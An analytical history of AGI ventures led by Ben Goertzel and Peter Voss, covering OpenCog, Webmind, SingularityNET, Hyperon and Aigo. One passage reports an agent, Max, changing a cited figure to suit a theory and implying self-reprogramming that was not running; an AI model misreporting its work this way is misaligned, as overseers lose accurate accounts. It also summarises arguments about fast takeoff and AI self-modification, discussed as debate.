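The two methods agree fairly well about who is at greater risk. But PLN gave all four answers the maximum confidence of 1, so the test shows little about how well it handles limited evidence. Harrigan and colleagues also used a larger problem, sorting scientific papers into categories. Human raters agree on 72% of the papers and Markov logic gets about 66% right, but the researchers gave no corresponding score for PLN.

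They then tried to improve PLN's performance with ECAN and found that it offered "little added value" on either problem. They suggested that attention would matter more if the program had to sort through many irrelevant facts.

Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation*, tested this prediction on the smoking problem. They added varying numbers of random smokers, each with five associates, and averaged the results over 100 runs. With ECAN, the time PLN needed to reach the right conclusions stayed in about the same range as they added more people. Without ECAN, PLN failed to reach those conclusions once there was an appreciable amount of irrelevant information.

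The experiment measured one method helping another, as the researchers had predicted two years earlier, but it is weak evidence for the whole design. They used a toy problem that they had modified to need attention, and compared PLN guided by ECAN only with PLN without guidance. A much simpler filter that restricted PLN to facts about the four people and their friends might have done as well. They also did not test ECAN without PLN's signals about surprising conclusions, so the experiment can't show how much the two-way exchange contributed.

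No one measured synergy across the complete system. *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, 2011) presented it as a hypothesis, and the next year Goertzel wrote that his group had observed it only in simple cases. In 2017 he proposed a mathematical definition based on how much effort it takes to get unstuck. For example, suppose PLN would need 60 seconds to solve a problem alone. If it could instead convert the problem for MOSES in 2 seconds, wait 10 seconds for an answer and convert that back in 3, it would save 45 seconds. Goertzel hoped such a definition would eventually help researchers evaluate how much synergy a design allows.

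### Goertzel's answer

Goertzel responded to the lack of evidence by arguing that no test would be meaningful until nearly the whole system was working. Testing PLN or MOSES alone might be interesting computer science, but it would reveal little about CogPrime as a thinking machine. He gave the example of a child-level task: "Build me something with blocks that I haven't seen before." To do this in the intended way, the system would need almost every part of the design, from language and memory to planning and the invention of new concepts. A programmer could much more easily write a special program for the same task, but its success would be little evidence of general intelligence.

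To assess progress before the project was finished, Goertzel proposed 14 areas of ability, including tool use, social understanding and arithmetic, with example tasks for a robot in a preschool. He would count good results in about half of them as very substantial progress. But he doubted that any test of partial progress could both convince sceptics and be impossible to pass with a program built specially for it.

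Goertzel's answer is partly reasonable, because if general intelligence appears only when many parts work together, poor results from one part do not refute the design. But the same argument makes a bad design hard to detect, since he estimated that completing such a system would take at least dozens of expert-years. The argument also doesn't apply to pairs of methods. If PLN, MOSES and ECAN can help one another overcome combinatorial explosions, combining two of them should often improve results on ordinary problems, and a small team can test that long before it has built the complete system.

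## What Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog delivered

Before he designed CogPrime, Goertzel had tried to build a complete thinking machine with Webmind, which had far more money than Novamente or OpenCog in its first nine years. Webmind's successors kept its main ideas and some of its engineers but had to fund the work in other ways.

### Webmind's rise

Goertzel and Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst, started the company in early 1997 under the name Intelligenesis. They wanted to build a program that could read the internet and understand much of it. Until the program was ready, they planned to sell software that used parts of it to predict financial markets from the news. According to Rogers, the company claimed that adding its text analysis to five trading models raised their share of winning trades from 57% to roughly 84%.

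*Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), written a week after the company closed, describes its funding. Pazer's family gave enough money for a few months. A *Wall Street Journal* column then attracted wealthy readers, and a small Chicago venture capital firm followed. One of its partners told prospective investors that if the thinking machine failed, they could at least say they had been in on "a really interesting swindle". Andy Siciliano, who had run foreign exchange at the bank UBS, also invested and became chief executive in April 1999. *Goertzel CV May 2021* puts the total raised at $21 million. The staff peaked at 130, of whom 60 worked in Brazil.

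Webmind sold a market predictor, a search engine, and a system that sorted documents by topic or by whether the writer was optimistic about a share. Its few customers included the American office of a Swiss bank. Goertzel said the sorting system was 98% accurate, compared with 40–60% for competing products, and blamed its weak sales on poor marketing. A gap that wide should have been easy to demonstrate on a customer's own documents, so either the figure came from favourable tests or buyers cared less about accuracy than he thought.

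None of these products ran the general AI, which the company called the AI Engine. Some used pieces of its code, and others used lists of related words and concepts that it had produced in advance. The engine was too slow and needed too many computers.

### Why Webmind closed

The financial causes are easier to establish. When internet shares collapsed in 2000, many of Webmind's likely customers stopped buying software. An overseas media company spent eight months negotiating a multimillion-dollar investment, then withdrew while the two sides were arranging the bank transfer. Siciliano's contacts promised more money, but much of it fell through after a minor scandal involving one of the investors. By then the company had large debts and little income, and it closed on 2 April 2001.

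Goertzel first blamed Webmind's failure on bad luck and poor preparation. By June, he was writing in *Cognitive Bioscience* (Goertzel, 2001) that Webmind "never had a credible business model". He thought its big mistake was switching from financial prediction to internet tools in 1999, when investors valued internet companies far more highly.

Webmind's programmers rewrote the core of the AI Engine in 1999 and early 2000 because the growing variety of its parts was straining the code. At the start of 2001 they completed version 0.5, the first in which all the modules worked together across many machines. It was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously. It also had hundreds of interacting settings, and experiments took too long for the team to run enough of them to find good values. Goertzel later called the choice of a Java-based framework a bad mistake. During the company's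 last weeks, one of the Brazilian engineers rewrote the most important parts of the system, which had contained over 750,000 lines of Java, in about 5,000 lines of C.

Webmind closed because it ran out of money, but the state of its engine helps explain why nobody rescued it. In its bankruptcy announcement, Webmind Inc. still gave mid-2002 as the engine's completion date. Goertzel considered the engine three-quarters finished, based on how much had been designed and programmed. The team had not yet started teaching the system, so they had no evidence that the finished engine would learn as intended.

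### Novamente and Biomind

About a dozen former Webmind employees planned a new company that would analyse data on genes and proteins and use the profits to develop AGI. Goertzel hoped that $1 million of investment would lead to revenue of $20–80 million in 2003. Biomind, the bioinformatics company he ran from 2002, raised a little over $400,000 and had seven programmers and biologists and one salesperson. It sold software for studying gene activity to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Researchers were still debating the causes of chronic fatigue syndrome two decades later, so Goertzel's claim that Biomind discovered its genetic basis is far too strong.

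Novamente, which Ben Goertzel founded in 2001, had 15 programmers and scientists and two sales staff. It won more than twenty consulting contracts. Its programmers wrote search tools for US Army intelligence, software that extracted facts from biomedical abstracts for the NIH, and systems that predicted share prices from the news. Money for AGI itself was scarcer. One of the few grants was $100,000 from the financier Jeffrey Epstein's foundation in 2001.

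Most of the consulting used only small parts of the general design. Goertzel (2007) said in a talk published early that year that customers needed "fairly simple stuff" for finding patterns or analysing language, and that none had wanted to fund a system that could reflect on itself. Novamente had developed its AGI in spare time since 2001 and had only just assigned three people to it full-time. Conscious Robots' *Ben Goertzel*, a profile from around then, puts the company's staff at more than 20, so perhaps one in seven was working mainly on AGI.

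In the same talk, Goertzel estimated that Novamente's programmers had implemented about 40% of the system. Six years earlier, he had thought its predecessor, Webmind, was three-quarters complete. The two figures measure different things, because Novamente was a new design in a different programming language, but they make it hard to believe that Webmind was a year away from success.

He had long disliked this way of working. In *Artificial General Intelligence Research* (2004), he wrote that living on small commercial projects was "not the right way to build a thinking machine". His nonprofit institute was then trying to raise $80,000 for a version that could talk and act in a simulated world, which it aimed to finish by the end of 2005.

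Larger funders turned Goertzel down. In 2005 the US defence research agency DARPA and the standards agency NIST both rejected Novamente's applications, he reported in *DARPA Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures Program* (2005). He said that NIST's reviewers had given him nearly the highest possible marks, and he suspected politics. A group of potential investors also made no serious offer. On his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben (2005), he guessed that they had found the design too complex to grasp.

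Virtual pets were the product that best suited both Novamente's business and its AI design, because customers would pay for an animal that learned, and the AI needed a body. Goertzel told The Escapist that he expected a strong market for them. Novamente made virtual dogs for the Electric Sheep Company, which developed content for virtual worlds, and planned to launch its pet software in an online children's game in April 2010. Goertzel still describes that launch as a future event in his 2021 CV, so the game was probably not a great success.

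### OpenCog and the Singularity Institute

OpenCog gave outside programmers access to part of Novamente's work. According to OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, the project had code from Novamente and a grant from the Singularity Institute, which from January 2008 paid for one full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and one part-time developer, Joel Pitt.

The eleven students whom Google funded that summer got mixed but useful results. According to the Google Open Source Blog's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008), one wrote a faster way to analyse the grammar of English sentences, and two others worked on OpenBiomind, a related package for biologists. Another made progress in moving PLN, the design's central reasoner, out of Novamente's private code. OpenCog had therefore opened to volunteers before its main reasoning system was fully in place, and much of the first year's work went into rebuilding what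 Novamente already had.

Goertzel held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute during this period, but the only research he directed there was OpenCog. The connection weakened after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as head of the Institute in early 2009. The Institute decided that OpenCog no longer fitted its focus, and Goertzel gave up the title in 2010, though he stayed on as an adviser.

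That October he explained his main disagreement with the Institute in an essay published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Readers influenced by the Singularity Institute had been telling him they hoped OpenCog would fail, because otherwise it might kill everyone. He called their view the "Scary Idea": anyone who built an advanced AGI without something close to a proof of its safety would very probably cause human extinction. He could not find the argument set out clearly anywhere, so he reconstructed it from four claims:

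1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly similar values might soon lose all respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reached a certain level, a fast takeoff would be fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Such a takeoff would probably end in disaster unless the AI's design was provably friendly.

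Goertzel found the first claim reasonably plausible and doubted the other three. He thought human values were robust, since they had already changed a great deal over history. He accepted that a fast takeoff was possible, but thought it very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human. He expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual.

He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. People cannot state precisely what they mean by "safe", and he suspected that any powerful mind with limited computing resources would be partly unpredictable. He wanted researchers to build simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and study how they behaved. Humanity could then decide whether to go further or pause.

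AI companies have since followed something like the first half of this plan. They have released increasingly capable systems, and researchers have learned much more about how AI misbehaves by studying them than they could have from theory alone. The second half was always doubtful. Goertzel listed a pause as an option, but he wrote in the same essay that the human race would not voluntarily halt technological progress.

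### Hong Kong and the robot Sophia

After the Institute's money ended, OpenCog's most important support came from Hong Kong, where a government innovation fund paid for three projects that Goertzel's companies carried out with Hong Kong Polytechnic University. Goertzel lists seven programmers working on video-game characters from 2010 to 2012, six on toy robots in 2013–14, and seven on conversational agents from 2014 to 2016. From 2011 to 2015 he was also chief scientist of Aidyia, a company that used AI to trade shares.

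In 2014 Goertzel became chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, which introduced the humanoid robot Sophia in 2016. Sophia gave speeches, appeared on television and received Saudi citizenship in October 2017, and many viewers took it for a thinking machine.

The robot Sophia could recite a speech that staff had written, answer questions through a chat system that chose among prepared replies, or connect to OpenCog. Its public appearances mostly used the first two, while OpenCog served mainly for experiments. Goertzel told The Verge in November 2017 that he would not call any of it AGI. He defended the performances partly on the grounds that a smiling robot convinced people that AGI was possible, while an explanation of logical inference did not. But people had written most of Sophia's words, so its fluent conversations were not evidence that his design worked.

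### The roadmap of 2011

OpenCog's *Roadmap*, published in 2011, gave 2019–2021 as the period for "Full-On Human Level AGI". The first milestone, due on 15 July 2011, was to demonstrate one game character learning from a human player about a simple world of blocks.

Goertzel's earlier goals put this milestone in perspective:

| Date of plan | Goal | Target |
|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | Complete Webmind's AI Engine, with human-level intelligence | Mid-2002 |
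| December 2004 | A Novamente agent that talks and acts in a simulated world | End of 2005 |
| Early 2007 | Powerful AGI "quite possibly" achieved | 2020, or about 2012 with enough funding |
| 2011 | An OpenCog character that learns in a world of blocks | July 2011 |
| 2011 | Full human-level AGI | 2019–2021 |

The second and fourth goals are very similar, though more than six years apart. In early 2007 the Novamente agent was learning to play fetch and to remember that a hidden object still existed, and Goertzel described the software as still a bit buggy. OpenCog had to rebuild some of this on a new code base, which explains part of the delay. But the team had no record of rapid progress on which to base a prediction of human-level AGI within ten years. In *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu acknowledged that designs of this kind were still "partially implemented and inadequately tested".

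By 2021, OpenCog had not produced a human-level AI, and its developers were rewriting the system as Hyperon. Goertzel attributed such delays to lack of money, and he had allowed for it in his forecasts. In a 2006 talk, he promised a positive Singularity in ten years only if people really tried. In 2009, The New Atlantis reported him as saying that seven years remained, on the same condition. He had also complained in 2004 that programmers lost too much time to unsuitable operating systems and languages.

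The funding was small. If the programmers on the three Hong Kong projects worked full-time for two years, one year and two years respectively, they contributed about 34 programmer-years, much of it on games, toys and dialogue. Goertzel thought the complete design would take at least dozens of expert-years, so OpenCog may never have had the minimum labor it needed.

Webmind is the main evidence against this explanation. It had over 80 scientists and engineers at its height and probably did more work in one year than those three projects did altogether, but it ended with a system too slow to teach. Goertzel could fairly reply that much of that effort went into learning what not to do, and that computers improved greatly afterwards. Still, Webmind was the only time before late 2017 that he had a large budget, and the extra programmers mostly produced more parts to tune.

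## OpenCog Hyperon and SingularityNET since 2017

Goertzel's money problems eased in 2017. He and several colleagues started SingularityNET that year, and in December it sold about $36 million worth of a new cryptocurrency in roughly a minute, whereas Webmind had taken four years to raise $21 million.

The buyers received digital tokens instead of shares. SingularityNET planned to run a marketplace for AI programs where customers would pay in these tokens, so a busy marketplace would make the tokens more valuable. Many buyers were probably just betting on the price, since the sale came at the height of a cryptocurrency boom. Unlike consulting, the sale let Goertzel pay programmers without first finding a customer for some simpler product. But SingularityNET kept some of the tokens, which tied its budget to their volatile price.

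### The marketplace and the case for decentralisation

A developer on the marketplace puts an AI program online, other people's software sends it requests, and the developer receives tokens for each successful request. SingularityNET also wanted the programs to work together. For example, to summarise a lecture in Portuguese, a coordinating program might choose a speech recogniser, a translator and a summariser by price, speed and reputation, then pass each one's output to the next. Jan Horlings, SingularityNET's chief product officer, wrote in *OpenCog Hyperon* that his team was still developing this coordinator in 2023. Meanwhile, most customers bought language models directly from the companies that trained them.

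Goertzel had wanted a decentralised AI since the 1990s, when he imagined Webmind running across the internet. He argues that a network could use idle home computers, phones and old cryptocurrency-mining centres, and could pay people around the world to contribute programs and data. He also argues that decentralisation would prevent any single company or government from controlling a powerful AGI. He gave the internet and the Linux operating system as models.

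The comparison with Linux works better for writing software than for training AI. A Linux contributor needs only an ordinary computer, but a large neural network trains on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Inside a data centre, an Nvidia H100 chip can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours, which is 72,000 times the speed of a home connection of 100 megabits a second. Researchers have trained smaller models over the internet by exchanging results less often, but home computers are still a poor substitute for a large laboratory's data centre.

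Hyperon, the new version of OpenCog, would still need fast communication even if, as Goertzel could argue, it relies less on giant neural networks. The blockchain software that SingularityNET chose for messages between Hyperon systems handled about 1,000 transactions a second on each processor, according to its designer, Greg Meredith. At one transaction per chain, a single processor would need almost 18 hours to get through the 64 million six-step chains of reasoning that the old design could face. Hyperon would therefore have to do most of its reasoning on local machines and use the blockchain only for exchanges between owners. *OpenCog Hyperon* also acknowledges that the system can run well on ordinary servers without decentralised infrastructure, so decentralisation is a choice about ownership and does not make the AI more capable.

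### Why the developers rewrote OpenCog

By about 2020, OpenCog was hard to use and did not scale well. Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov had connected it to Torch, a neural network library, but OpenCog was so much slower than Torch that the combination was inefficient. Goertzel had also worked out a mathematical description in which reasoning, program learning and attention were all ways of transforming one graph. He and the other developers decided to start again almost from scratch.

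Hyperon's developers kept the Atomspace, OpenCog's shared graph memory, but designed a version that could span many machines. It stores the properties of each node in one database and the connections between nodes in another, because no single database searched both well. A smaller local copy holds whatever a program is currently working on.

The team tried this on five servers with 300 million Atoms and called the response times "encouraging", but gave no figures. Potapov thought Hyperon would eventually need at least as much knowledge as a large language model takes in. Meta had trained Llama 2, released in July 2023, on 2 trillion word fragments, thousands of times the number of Atoms in the trial. The comparison is loose, because an Atom can hold more or less information than a word fragment.

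### How a MeTTa query works

The larger change was a new programming language, MeTTa. Goertzel had long thought that AGI researchers should avoid inventing languages, since some had spent thirty years doing so and built little else. He made an exception because the team already knew which algorithms it wanted to write.

A MeTTa program is a collection of entries in the Atomspace, stored in the same form as the facts it works on. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) describes it as the language in which Hyperon's learning methods would themselves exist. The virtual dog from the earlier system might store three facts and then run a query:

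```
(throws Bob ball)
(throws Anna stick)
(small-enough ball)

!(match &self
    (, (throws $person $thing) (small-enough $thing))
    (fetch $thing for $person))
```

The exclamation mark makes MeTTa run the query immediately, and `&self` refers to the Atomspace that contains the program, which is where the query searches. Words starting with a dollar sign are variables. The comma means both patterns must match, with each variable having the same value wherever it appears.

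1. The first pattern fits two facts. Either Bob threw the ball or Anna threw the stick.
2. The second pattern asks for a fact saying that the same object is small enough. There is one for the ball and none for the stick, so MeTTa drops the stick.
3. MeTTa fills in the last line and returns `(fetch ball for Bob)`.

If another program adds `(small-enough stick)`, the same query returns two answers. Rules are entries as well. The dog might have this one:

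```
(= (can-carry $x) (small-enough $x))
```

With this rule, MeTTa answers the question on the left by evaluating the expression on the right. A program can also find the rule with a query, delete it, and add a stricter one that checks weight. Every program that calls `can-carry` will then use the new rule.

This removes an obstacle to self-modification in the old OpenCog, where the developers ran some of the thinking processes outside the Atomspace. The AI still has to work out which changes would be improvements, as it would have with the Singularity Institute's Flare language. Programmers can also wrap ordinary Python code, or an entire neural network, as a single "grounded" Atom, which MeTTa can run but not read. If most of a Hyperon system's ability came from such a network, the AI could easily rewrite its rules about the network but not the network itself.

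Even small changes to MeTTa can unexpectedly break existing code. Adam Vandervorst, who works on the language, recalled a developer who had used the comma to represent a pair. The developer's code stopped working when the team later gave the comma a special meaning in queries. An AI rewriting itself could make the same kind of mistake, perhaps in the code it would need to repair the damage.

### PRIMUS and neural networks

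Hyperon is a platform, and PRIMUS is the design for a mind that would run on it. Goertzel developed PRIMUS from CogPrime and kept its main idea, cognitive synergy. The design has two main loops. One starts from a goal and looks for actions that would achieve it, as a dog does when its owner says "fetch". The other looks for patterns without any particular goal. For example, a dog might notice that its owner usually puts on shoes before going out, which could be useful the next time the dog wants a walk.

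Neural networks have a larger place in PRIMUS than they had in CogPrime. The simpler of two ways to include a network is to keep it external and give it an interface like an Atomspace's. For example, Hyperon might turn the pattern `(capital-of France $x)` into an English question, send it to a language model, and store the answer as an Atom. Potapov suggested treating such models as something like reflexes or skills, controlled by a reasoning system.

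The second way is to store a network's numbers inside Hyperon's own memory, according to Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes*, which summarize the project's white paper. Goertzel hopes to train such networks by predictive coding, in which each part of a network predicts the signals it will receive and adjusts when the prediction is wrong. Most networks learn by backpropagation, which sends errors back through the whole network, usually in a long training run before anyone uses it. Predictive coding could in principle let Hyperon keep learning as it works. *ActPC-Geom* (2025) proposes mathematical ways to speed up predictive coding, which has not replaced backpropagation in any leading language model.

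In 2023 Hyperon's developers argued that language models alone would not reach human-level intelligence, because they mostly recycled their training data and had trouble with long chains of reasoning, such as those needed for important new theorems. Language models have since proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, which makes this argument for needing something like PRIMUS much weaker. The developers may still be right that a model should keep learning after its training ends.

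### The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

In 2024 SingularityNET joined two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, in the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance. Fetch.ai made software agents that could trade with one another, and Ocean ran a market for data. The three projects agreed to merge their tokens into one, based on Fetch.ai's FET, with each SingularityNET or Ocean token worth about 0.433 FET. The organisations stayed separate. The cloud-computing company CUDOS joined the alliance later that year.

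The merger made the three groups financially dependent on one another before they had a common product. Ocean left in October 2025. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) gives Ocean's reasons as differences over governance and the token's economics. Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, gave a different account. He accused Ocean of converting 661 million of its tokens, which he said it had set aside for its community, into about 286 million FET and selling many of them. Ocean denied wrongdoing. The two figures match the agreed exchange rate, but the dispute was about who had the right to the tokens.

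The Alliance was supposed to show that independent groups could cooperate without a central owner, but within sixteen months its founding members were fighting over money. The dispute did not involve Hyperon's design.

### Agentverse and the number of agents

The most detailed outside examination of the Alliance's software covers Agentverse, Fetch.ai's platform for running AI agents and helping them find one another. In early 2026, Dey and Viradecha tested the 204 commands that the documentation listed for use by other programs. They found that 29, or about 14%, worked fully with the standard access key, and another 15 needed extra credentials or settings. Many commands in the newer version returned "not found".

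The platform's working features were reasonably quick. When Dey and Viradecha sent ten requests for each of eight common operations, average response times ranged from 0.16 to 0.25 seconds. But they listed 62 missing features. An agent could store simple labelled values but could not search its memory by meaning. All the agents in an account shared the same stored passwords. Developers had no separate place to test an agent before releasing it, and searches returned at most 10,000 entries, however many agents matched. Dey and Viradecha's description of the platform as a capable prototype was not hostile, since they admired its open design and hoped it would grow.

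They put the number of registered agents at over 36,000, a figure from another researcher. Miller (2026), in *Exploring Fetch.ai's Groundbreaking AI Agent Marketplace*, written for an investors' website only a few months later, gives 2.7 to 3 million. AgentStatus, a company that tests whether agents respond, says it monitors 5,848 active agents. These sources are probably counting different things. Anyone can register an agent without approval, so one person can add thousands that do nothing useful. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) raises the same doubt about a different registry, which attracted more than 170,000 agents in its first few months.

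None of these figures shows how many people pay to use an agent. They also describe a platform that Fetch.ai built, so they are not evidence of demand for SingularityNET's marketplace or for Hyperon.

### Hyperon Alpha 1 and OmegaClaw

The developers had expected Hyperon's supporting tools to go from early versions to full production between 2023 and 2025. In November 2025, the ASI Alliance released Hyperon Alpha 1 and a development network for ASI:Chain, its planned blockchain for AI agents. Developers could create accounts on the network and transfer test money. Goertzel described the new Atomspace and MeTTa as "extremely fast and scalable", but the announcement contained no measurements. According to the announcement, Hyperon was fast on sparse tasks that involved many patterns, and later modules would handle denser ones. Neural networks mostly do dense calculations, so the release did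 not yet include the part of PRIMUS that needed the most computing power.

Development of the blockchain, ASI:Chain, was also slow. In *DeAI After Mythos*, Goertzel described it as still in development in April 2026. Dey and Viradecha reported that it was in public testing that quarter, with a full launch planned for late 2026.

OmegaClaw, which Goertzel's group first called MeTTaClaw and then HyperClaw, was a more usable product. It imitates OpenClaw, a popular program that lets a language model work continuously on a computer, and adds Hyperon's memory and some logical reasoning. The SingularityNET researcher Patrick Hammer wrote the first version in a couple of hundred lines of MeTTa. Users must connect it to a language model, and ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw Core* lists Anthropic's Claude as the default.

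In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel described a long exchange with an OmegaClaw agent named Max Botnick. He had used several commercial language models to write a mathematical paper on when honesty benefits an intelligent agent. Max objected that an agent cannot correct false beliefs it cannot notice, and proposed regular checks that compare the agent's beliefs across contexts. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem to the paper. He considered the exchange a sign of real self-reflection, though he stressed that Max was not a human-level AGI.

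The objection was good, but the supporting evidence is shaky. Max cited an earlier test of seven beliefs about itself. It first wrote that a colleague's challenge had exposed five of them as inflated. Later it wrote that the colleague had caught two of the seven, and used that fraction as a value in Goertzel's new formula. Goertzel repeated both figures without noting the difference. A language model can easily adjust a story to suit the theory it has just read, and that seems to have happened here.

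The post's subtitle also says the agent reprogrammed itself. Max reported that it had written code for the checks, but the code was not yet running in its main loop.

Goertzel's evidence that the symbolic part helped was his impression that Max had more of a mind behind its words than an ordinary chatbot. He did not compare Max with the same language model without Hyperon. A useful test would give both versions the same long tasks and count how often each contradicted itself or forgot something important. Goertzel acknowledged that the agent made fairly light use of Hyperon's reasoning and lacked most of what PRIMUS requires, including predictive coding, the invention of new concepts, and good control over which conclusions to pursue.

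Goertzel has continued to make bold forecasts since human-level AGI failed to arrive by 2021. In *dr ben goertzel vs liron shapira*, Shapira gives Goertzel's latest date as 2029, with superintelligence following within months. For now, OmegaClaw gets most of its general ability from the kind of company that SingularityNET hoped to make unnecessary, though Goertzel expected to add many of the missing parts over the next year or so.

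## Adaptive AI and its turn from general intelligence to call centres

Peter Voss tried to sell the general AI itself, whereas Goertzel paid for his research with consulting contracts, grants and eventually a cryptocurrency. Voss had already built an accounting-software company in South Africa, taking it from a garage to 400 employees and a stock-market listing in seven years. He then spent about five years studying philosophy, psychology and computer science, and in 2001 he founded Adaptive AI, or a2i2 for short.

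### Intelligence as the ability to learn

Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, defined general intelligence as the skills a mind needs to acquire knowledge in any field, or "the ability to learn anything". The essay became a chapter of Goertzel and Pennachin's book on AGI. Voss cared much more about how a system gains knowledge than about how much it has. By his measure, a four-year-old who picks up the rules of an unfamiliar game has more general intelligence than a program that lists every known disease but can't learn about a new one.

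Voss wanted the system to learn incrementally and in real time, so that each experience would immediately change what it knew without retraining on all the earlier data. It also had to perceive and act, because the world supplies far more detail than any machine can process and the system has to choose where to look. Voss argued that when researchers select and tidy the data beforehand, they supply part of the intelligence themselves. He also thought a concept such as "dog" gets its meaning from features the system has sensed itself, so a database of typed-in facts about dogs would not be enough.

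Like the Singularity Institute, Voss wanted to build a seed AI, which would eventually redesign itself. His main provision for that stage was to give it access to its own settings and specifications, which would help only if it had already become a capable engineer.

### How the engine learned

The engine consisted of a central store of patterns, a control system, and a set of virtual senses and limbs that Voss called probes. He described the matching method as proprietary and published no formulas for it.

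1. A visual probe selects a ball and measures some of its features. If it records redness and size on a scale from 0 to 1, the ball might become the list (0.90, 0.32), which is called a feature vector.
2. The engine compares this vector with the patterns it has stored. One of them is (0.80, 0.30), with a tolerance of 0.15 for each feature. The new ball falls within that range, so the engine recognises it.
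3. The engine moves the stored pattern slightly towards the new example, perhaps to (0.81, 0.302). Voss called this "nudging". If no pattern had been close enough, the engine would have added a new one.
4. Links connect the pattern to others that occurred nearby or at the same time, such as the sound of the word "ball". Seeing the ball makes the engine readier to recognise the word.
5. Other links lead from patterns to actions. If moving towards the ball brings a reward, the engine strengthens that link. A trainer can also teach the action directly.

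All the patterns, links and actions belonged to one network, which grew denser where the data required it. The tolerances let the engine generalise in a simple way, so it could treat a ball it had never seen as a familiar sort of thing. It could also group patterns by any one feature, for example everything red. Another probe measured the engine's internal state so that the engine could adjust settings such as its learning rate.

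One advantage of this design is that adding a pattern for a block doesn't change the pattern for a ball, whereas a neural network that learns a new task by backpropagation can lose its skill at an old one. But the method works only if similar things have similar feature vectors. A red ball in deep shadow may produce colour values closer to a brown shoe's than to those of a well-lit red ball, so someone has to supply a probe that corrects for the shadow. Voss listed probes that adapt their own features among the areas AI researchers had neglected. Large neural networks later learned such features from data, but Adaptive AI never published a comparable solution.

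Voss left higher abilities, including deduction, language and the formation of abstract concepts, for future work. He believed that they would all grow out of the same basic mechanisms, and acknowledged that this was controversial.

### Three tests and no scores

Voss described three tests in simulated two-dimensional worlds. In the first, the engine monitored a building. It had to learn what the building normally looked like, scan it at low resolution, and look more closely when something changed. It would then report "yellow" for a minor disturbance it had seen before and "red" for anything else. In the second, it controlled a movable eye by voice command and had to name at least a hundred objects while a trainer kept teaching it new ones. In the third, it had to steer through a maze, around immovable and harmful objects, to reach hidden rewards.

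Voss conceded that other programs had done such things many times, but he thought it important that one engine could do all of them without task-specific programming. That would have been a notable result, but he did not report how many objects the engine named correctly, how long it took to train, or how often it got lost in the maze, and he did not compare it with other software. Because the company kept its algorithms secret, nobody outside could repeat the tests, and there is little evidence about its first seven years beyond its founder's description.

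### From the engine to the telephone

Adaptive AI completed its first engine in 2008, according to Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*, and then launched Smart Action, which automated phone calls for businesses. Dallas Innovates' *Fort Worth's SmartAction, Provider of AI‑Powered Virtual Agents to Contact Centers* says Smart Action started in 2009 in a small apartment near Los Angeles. Voss's biography on the podcast Digitally Curious describes Smart Action as the only call automation "powered by an AGI engine".

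Voss thought the business helped validate his approach, but it shifted the company's attention from general AI to each customer's needs. "Our AGI research was essentially halted," he said.

In Faggella's interview *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22*, Voss said that putting human knowledge into the system by hand was "always quicker and cheaper", and that the commercial pressure to do so was tremendous. Suppose a client wants callers to be able to check on an order. In a few days, a programmer can write a rule that asks for the order number, looks it up and reads out the result, and it will work for nearly every caller. A general learning system would first have to learn what an order is, and would make mistakes with the client's customers while it learned, so the client has no reason to wait for it. But the engine learns nothing from the rule that it can use for the next client, who needs different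 rules.

He had warned in his chapter that commercial considerations sometimes "hijack a project's direction", and he intended to keep commercial work on a separate track. With about a dozen people, the company probably could not staff both tracks properly.

### A second attempt, and the same turn

In 2014 Voss tried to restore the separation by founding a research company, AGI Innovations. Futurism reported $4 million in funding and a 30-month project to build the next engine, which would connect language understanding with perception. Faggella describes the phone business as a source of funding for this research. In a 2026 interview, *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, Voss recalled that Smart Action's investors did not share his interest in AGI, and that "we sold that company" before he assembled the new team.

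The new work became Aigo. Voss recalls in *The Secret is Out* that by about 2019 it had a prototype with several impressive demonstrations. His new investors then also wanted revenue soon, and the company went back to call centres, this time mainly with text chat. To make the system reliable quickly, the staff added many handwritten rules about language, logic and business. Voss calls this the "Narrow AI Trap" and wrote that he had stepped into it "with eyes wide open".

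Voss's best-known customer was the American flower and gift retailer 1-800-Flowers, which used to hire 3,000 temporary workers for the two weeks around Valentine's Day. He said Aigo automated 90% of the retailer's chat support. He also said that preparing it for this one job took several hundred thousand dollars' worth of work, because people had to enter the business rules and definitions.

That cost is the best evidence against calling the commercial system an early AGI. Voss's own test for AGI is whether a system can learn a new job as easily as a person can. A new call-centre employee reads the manuals, listens to some calls and starts work, which his system could not do. Aigo ended up with much the same weakness that Voss and Shane Legg, then at Adaptive AI, had criticised in Novamente in the 2007 book. Novamente's designers programmed its high-level reasoning by hand, which Voss and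 Legg thought would make it brittle and leave its concepts without real meaning.

### *Concepts is All You Need*

Voss restated his position in two papers with the computer scientist Mlađan Jovanović. The more technical one, *Concepts is All You Need* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023), argued that an AGI should store its knowledge as vectors in a single graph, where each concept has as many features as it needs. This is recognisably the design from the 2007 book. The paper also reported that Aigo's graph could complete a million searches in 0.45 seconds, while Neo4j, a widely used graph database, took 747 seconds. However, a program can search its own memory faster than it can send requests to an external database, and the comparison tested only how quickly each could find a node.

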